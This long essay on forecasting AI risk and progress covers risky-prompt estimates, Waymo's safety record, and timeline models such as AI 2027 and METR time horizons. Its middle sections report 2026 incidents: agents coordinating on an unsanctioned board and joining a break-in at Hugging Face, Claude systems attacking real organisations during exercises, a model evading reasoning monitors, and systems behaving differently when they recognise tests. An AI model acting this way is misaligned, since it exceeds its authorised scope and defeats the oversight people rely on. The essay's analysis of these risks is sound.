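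The wording of a harmful request can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another AI system reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. This is an extreme case from many comparisons, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common. A low probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the request in general.

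Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to forecast the worst cases in the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But the researchers divided the rewordings at random, and with 25 versions of each request, almost every request had some versions in both parts. The experiment shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings of familiar requests, but it doesn't test new kinds of request, where a missing type of input would harm the forecasts most.

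The chatbot company could run that harder test itself by sorting its prompts into types, leaving out one type at a time, and checking how far the forecast from the remaining prompts falls below the worst case in the full set. If leaving out role-playing prompts makes the forecast a thousand times too low, the company should allow for an error at least that large from prompt types it has not thought of.

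## What accidents and operating records reveal about earlier forecasts

Operating records contain real surprises, rather than ones simulated by leaving a type of prompt out of a test. Driverless cars have a long record, which researchers can compare with human driving.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet must drive before its record is informative about deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as a trial, the rule of three gives the number of miles without a death that would show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than human drivers:

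$$n\approx\frac{2.996}{1.09\times 10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance.

That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer fleet about 99. Counts of that size vary by about ten in either direction by chance, so a shorter drive would often fail to show the difference. Injuries are far more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human rate of reported injuries.

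By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. Even if nobody had died in any crash involving its cars, the 95% upper confidence bound on its death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. Waymo considers this mileage too low for a useful comparison of deaths.

The injury record is much stronger. Waymo's cars were in about 182 crashes that injured someone, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,023 that Waymo estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They were in 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers, or about 95% fewer. Three is a small number, but allowing for chance alone, the true reduction is very unlikely to be below about 85%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent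 body, studied about 50 million of Waymo's earlier miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

These results apply only to city streets, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. Even on city streets, Waymo's cars drive an unusual mix of roads. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of the Waymo crashes in the Institute's study happened where the speed limit was under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% for human drivers. The benefit also depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. On roads where most crashes are rear-end, the reduction would probably be closer to half than to four-fifths.

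### A closed lane and a fleet of identical drivers

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It paused freeway service in May 2026 and filed a recall in June that described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. It changed the software and returned to freeways in July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into the same closure on Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California barred the cars from its freeways on November 11. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the work-zone incidents.

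The 82% figure covers different roads and a different outcome, so none of this contradicts it. But it would be wrong to use it as a forecast for freeway work zones, because the 271 million miles include none. The relevant trials are the closures the cars have encountered. If a fleet had passed ten of them safely, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would still be 26% per closure.

Failures also cluster differently in a fleet than among human drivers. Suppose 4,000 people meet an unfamiliar road layout, each with an independent 1% chance of getting it wrong. About 40 will get it wrong, almost certainly between 20 and 60. Now suppose 4,000 cars run the same software and all respond in the same way, with a 1% chance that the response is wrong. The average is again 40, but there is a 99% chance that no car gets it wrong and a 1% chance that they all do. Such a fleet will probably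 have no failures on record before all its cars fail at once.

Real cars fall somewhere between these extremes, because they arrive in different lanes and at different moments. But several Waymo cars have shared other failures. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists cars entering flooded streets, passing stopped school buses and shutting down in a power cut. Each new situation is closer to one trial of the software than to thousands of trials of separate drivers. The November incidents also happened after Waymo had made corrections for similar ones in May, so a repair is weak evidence that a known fault is gone until the cars have encountered more closures.

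One objection to Kalra and Paddock is that they ignore everything known about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to engineers' prior confidence. Suppose they give a 90% chance that the fleet's death rate is a tenth of the human rate and a 10% chance that it is double the human rate. A hundred million miles without a death would then raise the 90% to 98.6%, and that is far fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The gain depends on the engineers having good grounds for the 90% and on conditions staying the same. The message describes unchanged conditions as the best possible case, useful mainly for showing how overoptimistic some safety claims are.

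### Assumptions that failed in 2026

Two episodes in 2026 showed that actual conditions differed from those AI developers had assumed. Nobody appears to have published a probability for either episode beforehand, so they can be used to test the assumptions behind forecasts of AI behaviour, but not anyone's calibration.

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test, each supposedly cut off from the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they seemed to be acting mainly to learn how the test was scored.

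The assumption that each agent was a separate trial failed. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would discover a harmful action on its own. In 20,000 separate runs, the forecaster should expect about two such agents. But if an agent that discovers it can tell a thousand others, and most join in, there is an 86% chance of an incident involving hundreds. On the message board, more than 90% of the 533 agents active during the attack quickly joined it. Even a precise failure rate for agents working alone would have left out this spread between agents, which was the main reason the incident was so large.

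Anthropic wrongly assumed that a simulated exercise had no connection to the real world. In September, it described four incidents, comprising seven runs, in which its Claude systems broke into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but an error had left the connection open. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. None had included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

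Closing the connection would have prevented these four incidents, but it wouldn't have changed how the systems behave when they have access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

Two very different failure rates emerge from these events. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. When Anthropic later built a simulated version of the situation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer systems, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The lower rate averages over many runs that need not have contained the dangerous combination of circumstances,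 while the higher rates assume that combination:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{situation})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{situation})$$

If the situation arose in one run in 20,000 and led to harm 80% of the time, the overall rate of harm would be one in 25,000. But Anthropic doesn't know how often the situation arises in ordinary use, and its automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. The 82% is therefore a conditional forecast at best, and nobody can turn it into an overall rate without estimating how often the situation arises.

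OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. In a new test based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

But OpenAI also found that Astra could evade monitors that read its written reasoning, though mostly in tests where it was told to try. Those tests can't show how often it would do so unprompted, but they undermine the assumption that behaviour is good whenever the monitor raises no alarm. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario in which AI systems take over the world, had predicted that they would come to rely less on written reasoning. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, Astra did so months earlier than the scenario predicted.

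### Why recognising a test distorts the measured rate

Astra's good results may not carry over to real use. In its written reasoning, Astra mentioned being in a test much more often than Sol did, as Transformer also reports. Astra also writes down less of its reasoning, so it may recognise tests even more often than it mentions them. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, concluded that this limited the value of its own results.

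The size of the distortion depends on four quantities. Let *a* be the share of test runs that the AI system treats as tests and *b* the share of real uses that it mistakes for tests. Let *r*₁ be its failure rate when it thinks it is in a test and *r*₀ its failure rate otherwise. Then

$$\text{measured rate}-\text{real rate}=(a-b)(r_1-r_0)$$

Suppose a system fails 1% of the time when it classifies a situation as real use and 0.1% of the time when it classifies it as a test. If it recognises 80% of tests and never mistakes real use for a test, the failure rate measured in testing is 0.28%, less than a third of the 1% rate in real use. An earlier version with the same two failure rates that recognised only 40% of tests would have a measured rate of 0.64%. The developer would see measured failures fall by more than half between versions, although the rate in real use had stayed at 1%.

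Discarding the runs in which the system mentions being tested only partly corrects the measured rate. If the system recognises 800 of 1,000 tests but mentions only half of those, 600 runs remain. It recognised the test in 400 of them, so the measured rate rises only to 0.4%.

In the Anthropic incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, which shows why *b*, the share of real uses mistaken for tests, also matters. Suppose a system fails 10% of the time when it classifies its situation as a test and 0.1% of the time otherwise. If it correctly identifies 80% of tests and mistakes 1% of real uses for tests, it will fail in about 8% of tests and 0.2% of real uses. The test then overstates the risk fortyfold, and about half of the real failures occur in the 1% of uses mistaken for tests.

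What a system writes about its situation may also be an excuse for its actions rather than their cause. When Anthropic replayed the original incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The simulated version of the incident, taken alone, would suggest that the system's belief was decisive, because it never took a severely harmful action in a run where it had described both the computers and the people as real.

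Claude Opus 4.7's behavior depended more on permission than on realism. It acknowledged that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. In replays of the unmodified incident, it acted against the company's site 69% of the time. The rate was 67% with an added record showing that the company had existed for years, 23% with a notice on the site forbidding access, and zero with an instruction from the operator. More realistic tests would not have corrected the measured rate for this system.

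### From small harms to large ones

Small accidents are common enough to count, so a forecaster might use them to estimate how often large ones will happen. Earthquakes, for instance, have a regular relation between size and frequency, and a power law gives the same kind of relation for harm. If *N*(*s*) is the yearly number of accidents with at least *s* deaths, then

$$N(s)=N(1)\,s^{-\alpha}$$

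The exponent *α* determines how quickly accidents become rarer as they get worse. When *α* is 1, an accident ten times as deadly is ten times as rare. The method extends a line beyond the data, much as Jones and colleagues did for risky prompts, but here the line describes harm.

Suppose AI systems cause 100 fatal accidents a year, and a forecaster estimates *α* to be 1 from one year's accidents. The standard error is about *α* divided by the square root of the number of accidents, or 0.1, so the 95% range is roughly 0.8 to 1.2. The table shows the frequency the line predicts for accidents of different sizes.

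| *α* | At least 100 deaths | At least 10,000 deaths | At least 800 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5 a year | One in 16 years | One in 130,000 years |
| 1.0 | One a year | One in 100 years | One in 8 million years |
| 1.2 | 0.4 a year | One in 630 years | One in 480 million years |

The uncertainty is a factor of about six for accidents with at least 100 deaths, and a few more years of data would reduce it. It is a factor of more than 3,000 for the death of a tenth of humanity, even if the power law holds up to that scale.

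There are good reasons to expect that the line won't hold. A single car crash can kill only the people who are there, so the curve for crashes must eventually fall below the line, which then overstates the risk of the largest accidents. On the other hand, a catastrophe may have a cause that small accidents don't share, such as a fault that disables every car at once. If such a cause has a one in 100,000 chance each year of killing 800 million people, that is 80 times the chance predicted by the middle line in the table, and a hundred ordinary accidents could show no sign of it.

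Waymo's figures allow a small test of forecasting serious crashes from less severe ones. Its human benchmark has one serious or fatal crash for about every 18 injury crashes. Applying that ratio to Waymo's 182 injury crashes gives a forecast of about ten serious or fatal ones. There were three, and the chance of three or fewer would be about 1% if ten were the right expectation. The forecast was cautious, but it was too high by a factor of about three after a single step up in severity. The cars evidently change the proportion of crashes that are serious as well as the number of crashes.

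The work-zone incidents show the opposite weakness. Because nobody was hurt, they add nothing to a curve of injuries, even though California's regulator considered them an imminent hazard. Counting near misses would include them, but someone would have to judge how bad each one could have been.

Missing reports can also distort the curve. Waymo cites federal estimates that human drivers fail to report 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. Suppose there are 1,000 crashes, including 100 with injuries, and an injury crash counts as ten times as bad. The true *α* is 1, but at those rates the reports contain only 428 crashes, 68 of them with injuries, which gives an *α* of about 0.8. Extending the line to accidents 10,000 times worse than an injury crash produces a forecast about four times too high. If the worst accidents were the ones missing, the forecast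 would be too low.

### Missing incidents and hindsight

The number of trials is often missing for AI systems. According to ConsumerAffairs, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could calculate a crash rate for Waymo only because Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, which other companies don't have to do. Crash counts are also hard to compare, since driverless companies must report bumps that most people would ignore. The Institute judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes were serious enough that an ordinary driver would have told the police.

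An AI company that searches its records thoroughly will appear to have more incidents than one that doesn't look. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found all four, with no others as severe. That is reassuring, but four known incidents are a small test of a search, because a method with only a 47% chance of detecting each one would still find all four about one time in twenty.

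The four known incidents may also have been easier to find than those that remain undetected. In the Claude Mythos 5 incident, one of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of the system's actions because the system's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. If incidents with persuasive explanations are more likely to go unnoticed, the known cases will make AI systems look more candid than they are.

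Outside investigations can reduce this bias, but so far they have been limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and focused mostly on one week of the agents' activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that, apart from the removals they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR, the evaluation group where two of the investigators work, wants fuller investigations to establish which safeguards were active and whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Forecasters need those details to judge what an incident implies about other conditions.

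An incident can seem predictable once it is public. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) guards against this by listing five things that Cotra, one of the investigators, had wrong when she began. For example, she had expected a few agents and thought they were trying to steal answers. Her list is unusually candid, but she wrote it afterwards, and it concerns an attack that had already happened. Anthropic described its own incidents in July as closer to operational failures, then withdrew that view in September because it had relied too heavily on what the systems wrote about their own beliefs.

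Hindsight also affects which forecasts people remember. Suppose a forecaster gives 50 unrelated disasters a 2% chance each. If those estimates are right, there is a 64% chance that at least one disaster will happen. If exactly one does, the whole set is well calibrated, but critics may still quote the 2% as a blunder. Someone who issues 50 vague warnings can probably point to one that came true, which is just as misleading.

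At the end of August 2026, Cotra also predicted that leading AI agents would likely be capable within six months of setting up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. She gave no numerical probability, and agents could have the capability without using it, so six months without a known incident would not show that she was wrong. The forecast would be much easier to score if it gave the probability that a named test would demonstrate the capability by a given date.

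## Models of AI progress and how they fared against the data

Cotra based her August forecast on what she had seen inside one company. In 2020 she had published a far more formal forecast, which used a compute-based model to estimate when AI would transform the economy. Such models estimate the computation needed to train a transformative AI system and then project when a developer could afford it. They typically take the computing capacity of the human brain as the target, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND.

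Cotra's projection depends on how much developers will spend, how much computation a dollar buys, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. Her median date was around 2050. A retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that she was close on spending and hardware prices, but that she had assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year when they actually improved by about 200%. She took the 30% figure mainly from one paper about one image-recognition task.

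A 30% yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency compounds to 3.7-fold over five years, while a yearly tripling (a 200% gain) compounds to 243-fold. Suppose the target is a million times today's effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms), and spending and hardware together contribute a factor of 2.5 a year. The target is then about twelve years away at the slower rate of algorithmic progress and seven at the faster one.

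Sarma and colleagues report that versions with updated trends centre on about 2030. But better trend data can't establish what the target should be. Estimates of the brain's capacity differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that matching it would produce human-level AI. Even at the faster rate, a thousandfold error in the target moves the forecast date by more than three years.

### The length of tasks AI systems can complete

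METR's time horizon measures AI progress by observable task performance instead of by comparison with the brain. METR records how long human experts take to finish a set of tasks, runs AI systems on the same tasks, and finds the task length at which each system succeeds half the time. The tasks range from one-second steps to research problems that take an expert eight hours. This puts GPT-2 and its far more capable successors on a single graph, as the blog Second Thoughts explains in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months.

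A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the 80% horizon also doubles every seven months, it will take two years to reach 4 hours 49 minutes. The 50% figure was very uncertain, with an upper limit above 20 hours that METR attributed to limited test data.

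Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of four. On typical internal tasks at AI companies, he thinks horizons are two or three times shorter than on METR's. A system with a five-hour horizon on METR's tasks might therefore have a horizon of 100 hours on the easily checked tasks and about two hours on the internal ones. Passing a test can also overstate usefulness. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automated tests in a standard benchmark.

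To get a date from the trend, a forecaster has to decide what horizon would let AI systems replace programmers, because no measurement gives that number.

### Two curves through the same points

The forecaster also has to choose a curve. Suppose a time horizon has doubled four times in two years and now stands at five hours. One forecaster assumes every doubling took six months. Another assumes the first took seven months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. The two curves never differ by more than 16% over those two years, far less than the uncertainty in the figure for Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how many months each curve takes to reach longer horizons.

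| Horizon reached | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month (160 hours) | 30 | 19 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 52 | 27 |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 72 | 33 |
| Unlimited | Never | 46 |

The two forecasters disagree by two years about when AI will reach a work-year horizon. In the second forecast, the horizon becomes infinite six months before it reaches a work-year in the first.

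When the doubling time shrinks, the forecast hardly depends on today's horizon. If that horizon were five minutes instead of five hours, the steady curve would reach a work-year almost three years later, but the faster curve would reach it less than nine months later. The faster curve's later doublings take so little time that a few more add little delay.

The timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 gave heavy weight to a curve of this kind. That June, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a physicist who blogs as titotal, argued that the curve would reach infinity within a few years almost regardless of the starting horizon, and that the historical data gave it little support. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, replied that titotal had found some mistakes, most of which the team would fix, and paid a $500 bounty. He maintained that the critique did not overturn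 the main conclusion that superhuman AI coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

The case for the faster curve was mainly conceptual. An AI system that can finish a one-month project may need few new skills for a two-month project. A system as good as people at everything could handle tasks of any length, so its horizon would have to become infinite at some point. These are reasonable arguments for some acceleration, but they don't show that each doubling will take a tenth less time than the last, or that the acceleration has begun. The critique therefore weakened the model's dates more than the claim that early dates were possible.

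By August 2026 the modellers had largely moved on from this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list two "huge weaknesses" of time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve.

### AI systems that speed up AI research

Acceleration could also come from AI systems doing AI research. Forecasting models that include this feedback borrow an equation from the economics of growth. In a simplified form, with *S* for the efficiency of AI software and *R* for research effort, it is

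$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt}=c\,R^{\lambda}S^{-\beta}$$

One model of AI progress sets the growth rate of software efficiency, *S*, equal to *c* · *R*^λ · *S*^(−β). Research effort, *R*, combines human work, AI work and the computation used for experiments. The exponent *λ* is below one if adding researchers brings diminishing returns, *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and *c* sets the pace. If better software increases research effort in proportion to *S*^α, the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(αλ−β). As software improves, the growth rate then rises if *αλ* is larger than *β* and falls if it is smaller.

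A modest error in estimating either the speedup from AI assistance or the slowdown from harder problems can reverse a forecast of software progress. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency speeds up research by 30% through better AI assistance, while harder problems slow it by 20%. Research speed is then multiplied by 1.3 × 0.8, or 1.04, so each doubling takes about 4% less time than the last. If harder problems slow research by 25% instead, the multiplier is 0.975 and progress gradually slows.

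There is decent data for some inputs to such models. Sarma and colleagues report that the computation used to train leading systems has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. The strength of the feedback is much harder to measure, because AI systems have never done most of the research. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander calls it one of the biggest blank spots in his forecast and writes that nobody knows how research progresses when there is far more talent than computation.

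The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has a full model with many more parameters, but in August it also published a version with only three. It concerns coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If *u*₀ is today's uplift and the excess over 1 doubles every *d* months, the time until uplift reaches a threshold *U* is

$$t=d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U-1}{u_0-1}\right)$$

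The threshold represents an automated coder, a system so useful that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, chose an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The formula gives 21 months, or May 2028. The next table shows the results of changing one input at a time, using alternatives from the same post.

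| Input changed | Arrival of an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.04, the low end of a METR study | April 2030 |
| Current uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from survey trends | November 2027 |
| Threshold of 32, from the full model | September 2028 |

Researchers could measure today's uplift now, but the threshold is a guess in either version. Today's uplift also accounts for the widest range in the table. METR's study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Staff surveys probably overestimate uplift. In an earlier METR trial, which Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

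The August update extrapolated coding uplift, time horizons and company revenue separately, and all three gave Kokotajlo similar dates. He described the methods as independent and took their agreement as some reason for more confidence. But he chose the parameters for all three himself, so the agreement does little to rule out a shared error. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

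Few outsiders can catch such an error. Sarma and colleagues find that single teams or individuals usually produce the influential models, and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce their results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. The titotal critique is a rare example of the scrutiny they want. Forecasts from different people can also share assumptions. Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler model with eight parameters, which predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, but he based it on the AI Futures model. Alexander writes that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's dates. Treating these as three independent forecasts would count one group's assumptions several times.

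### How the published forecasts turned out

No forecast of transformative AI has come due, but several forecasts of the steps towards it have. *The unseen acceleration* (Transformer, 2025) reports that the leading AI system had a time horizon of 41 minutes in December 2024. Doubling every seven months would bring that to 2 hours 15 minutes a year later. The best system METR had tested by then reached 2 hours 53 minutes, and shortly afterwards METR published a result for Claude Opus 4.5 that was more than twice the forecast.

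*METR Time Horizons* recounts that METR's original report had also said the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months, based on only six data points. Those rates would have given a range from 3 hours 36 minutes to almost 11 hours, which includes the result for Claude Opus 4.5. The recent trend was much noisier than METR's headline trend, which covered more data, but it gave the better forecast.

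| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Algorithms improve by 30% a year | About 200% a year |
| METR's seven-month trend, 2025 | Horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes by December 2025 | 2 hours 53 minutes, then 4 hours 49 minutes |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A detailed path to mid-2026 | 70–90% of the predicted pace |
| Greenblatt, for 2026 | AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 | About 1.7 at Anthropic |
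| AI Futures model, August 2026 | Less than a 4% chance of a factor of 1.7 by November | About 1.7 at Anthropic |

Four of the five forecasts underestimated progress. That isn't strong evidence of a general bias, because the last two rows depend on the same estimate for a single company, and forecasts that attract attention are not a random sample.

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, at least until the autumn, and its authors graded it themselves. They judged its account of early 2026, which centred on coding automation, very accurate. It had put Chinese developers about six months behind the leading American company, while a comparison of benchmark scores suggested about four. Its largest quantitative error was in how much the public would care about AI. The scenario also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, which had not happened.

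An average over so many measures can hide the most important one. A discussion on Second Thoughts points out that in an earlier grading, the overall pace was 65% of the prediction, but AI's contribution to research was only 17% of what was predicted. The 65% came largely from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. *AI 2027* was therefore roughly on course for things that are easy to predict from spending and trend lines, but far behind on the feedback from AI into research that was supposed to produce an intelligence explosion.

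The forecasters' own dates moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's expected date slipped to "around 2030" in December 2025, as The Independent reported in *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. His median for an automated coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 in August. These shifts are small compared with the stated uncertainty. In August, Lifland's median was January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070.

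### Evidence that AI is accelerating research

On November 5, 2026, METR published an investigation of progress inside Anthropic that changed the assessment of *AI 2027*. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

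Together these figures imply that AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) get the same number in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and calculate that it puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. So within a few months, the scenario's forecast of AI's contribution to research went from much too high to too low. Part of the change came from better information, because METR had scores for systems that Anthropic had not released. Without those scores, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could argue that progress was steady apart from a single jump in early 2026.

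The benchmark index is the main reason for caution. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. Those are the tasks on which Greenblatt found AI systems unusually far ahead. METR also said that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. It estimated that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.3 to 3. At the low end, AI would account for a factor of only about 1.2.

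Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions leave the most influential measurement in the field without a replication.

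Other evidence points to a speed-up but doesn't establish its size. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its best internal system made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, the increase in code implies a more than twofold uplift.

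Even if AI sped up research by a factor of exactly 1.7, that would not establish an intelligence explosion. If the pace then stayed constant, eight years of work would take a little under five. An explosion requires each improvement to speed up the next by more than rising difficulty slows it, for long enough that AI systems take over the research. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, and METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it had little confidence in that finding. Research without humans therefore remains untested, and high benchmark scores don't show how fast it would go.

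Lifland and colleagues tried to project beyond that point in November by running their existing model and keeping only the simulated futures that matched the factor of 1.7. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace a company's entire human research staff, was February 2027. But the model had given such an acceleration a probability of less than 4%. If the model missed the acceleration because its structure is wrong, the few matching simulations are a poor guide to what comes next. They looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but most of those extrapolations also start from METR's estimate.

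### What divides the forecasts of late 2026

Everyone who wrote the November update now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Mowshowitz, who is also very worried, disagrees in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, gave his estimates in a debate that podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27.

| Forecaster | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
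| Lifland and colleagues | Will AI beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028? | 35–65% |
| Mowshowitz | Will a superhuman AI researcher arrive in 2027? | Under 50%, but not far under |
| Erdil | Will an intelligence explosion yield AI better than any human expert before 2029? | About 20% |
| Erdil | When will full automation arrive? | Median of 2040 |

The first and third answers are to different questions, so they conflict less directly than they seem to. Erdil's 20% covers only one route to AI that good, so his probability for any route must be at least as high. The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If there were a 30% chance of a slowdown that ruled out success before 2028, their 35–65% would become about 25–46%. This brings the forecasts closer, but Erdil's question also allows an extra year, so some disagreement probably remains. His median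 for full automation is a forecast of something different, because an AI system can outperform experts years before companies have reorganised around it.

Sarma and colleagues write that forecasters disagree partly about bottlenecks. If AI systems did 90% of research work instantly and people did the rest at their current speed, research would go only ten times as fast. The computing power available for experiments could impose a similar limit. Forecasters who expect an explosion think capable systems would find ways around such limits, for example by choosing better experiments. Forecasters also disagree about whether rapid gains on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to choosing research directions, where feedback is slow and ambiguous.

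Records of which research tasks AI agents complete without help would be evidence on both points. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express, but a single average success rate would be a poor guide to how close it is. Suppose agents can do 80% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 20% of the work of choosing what to try next. If a project needed equal amounts of both kinds of work, and agents did their share instantly, the project would go twice as fast. Perfect monitoring would make it only 2.5 times as fast, because people would still do 80% of the work of choosing what to try next.

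Forecasters would learn the most from measuring both task success and the overall pace of progress. Suppose agents start completing most research tasks that last weeks, including those they now often fail, while training computation keeps growing at its usual rate. If progress then speeds up with each new generation of AI systems, the case for an explosion becomes much stronger. If agents do more and more of the work but the pace stays near twice its old level, forecasters should give more weight to bottlenecks. Sarma and colleagues note that more automation may be needed just to sustain the current rate of progress, so a rising share of automated work is not enough to distinguish these cases without a measure of output.

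## Expert panels, forecasting tournaments and AI forecasters

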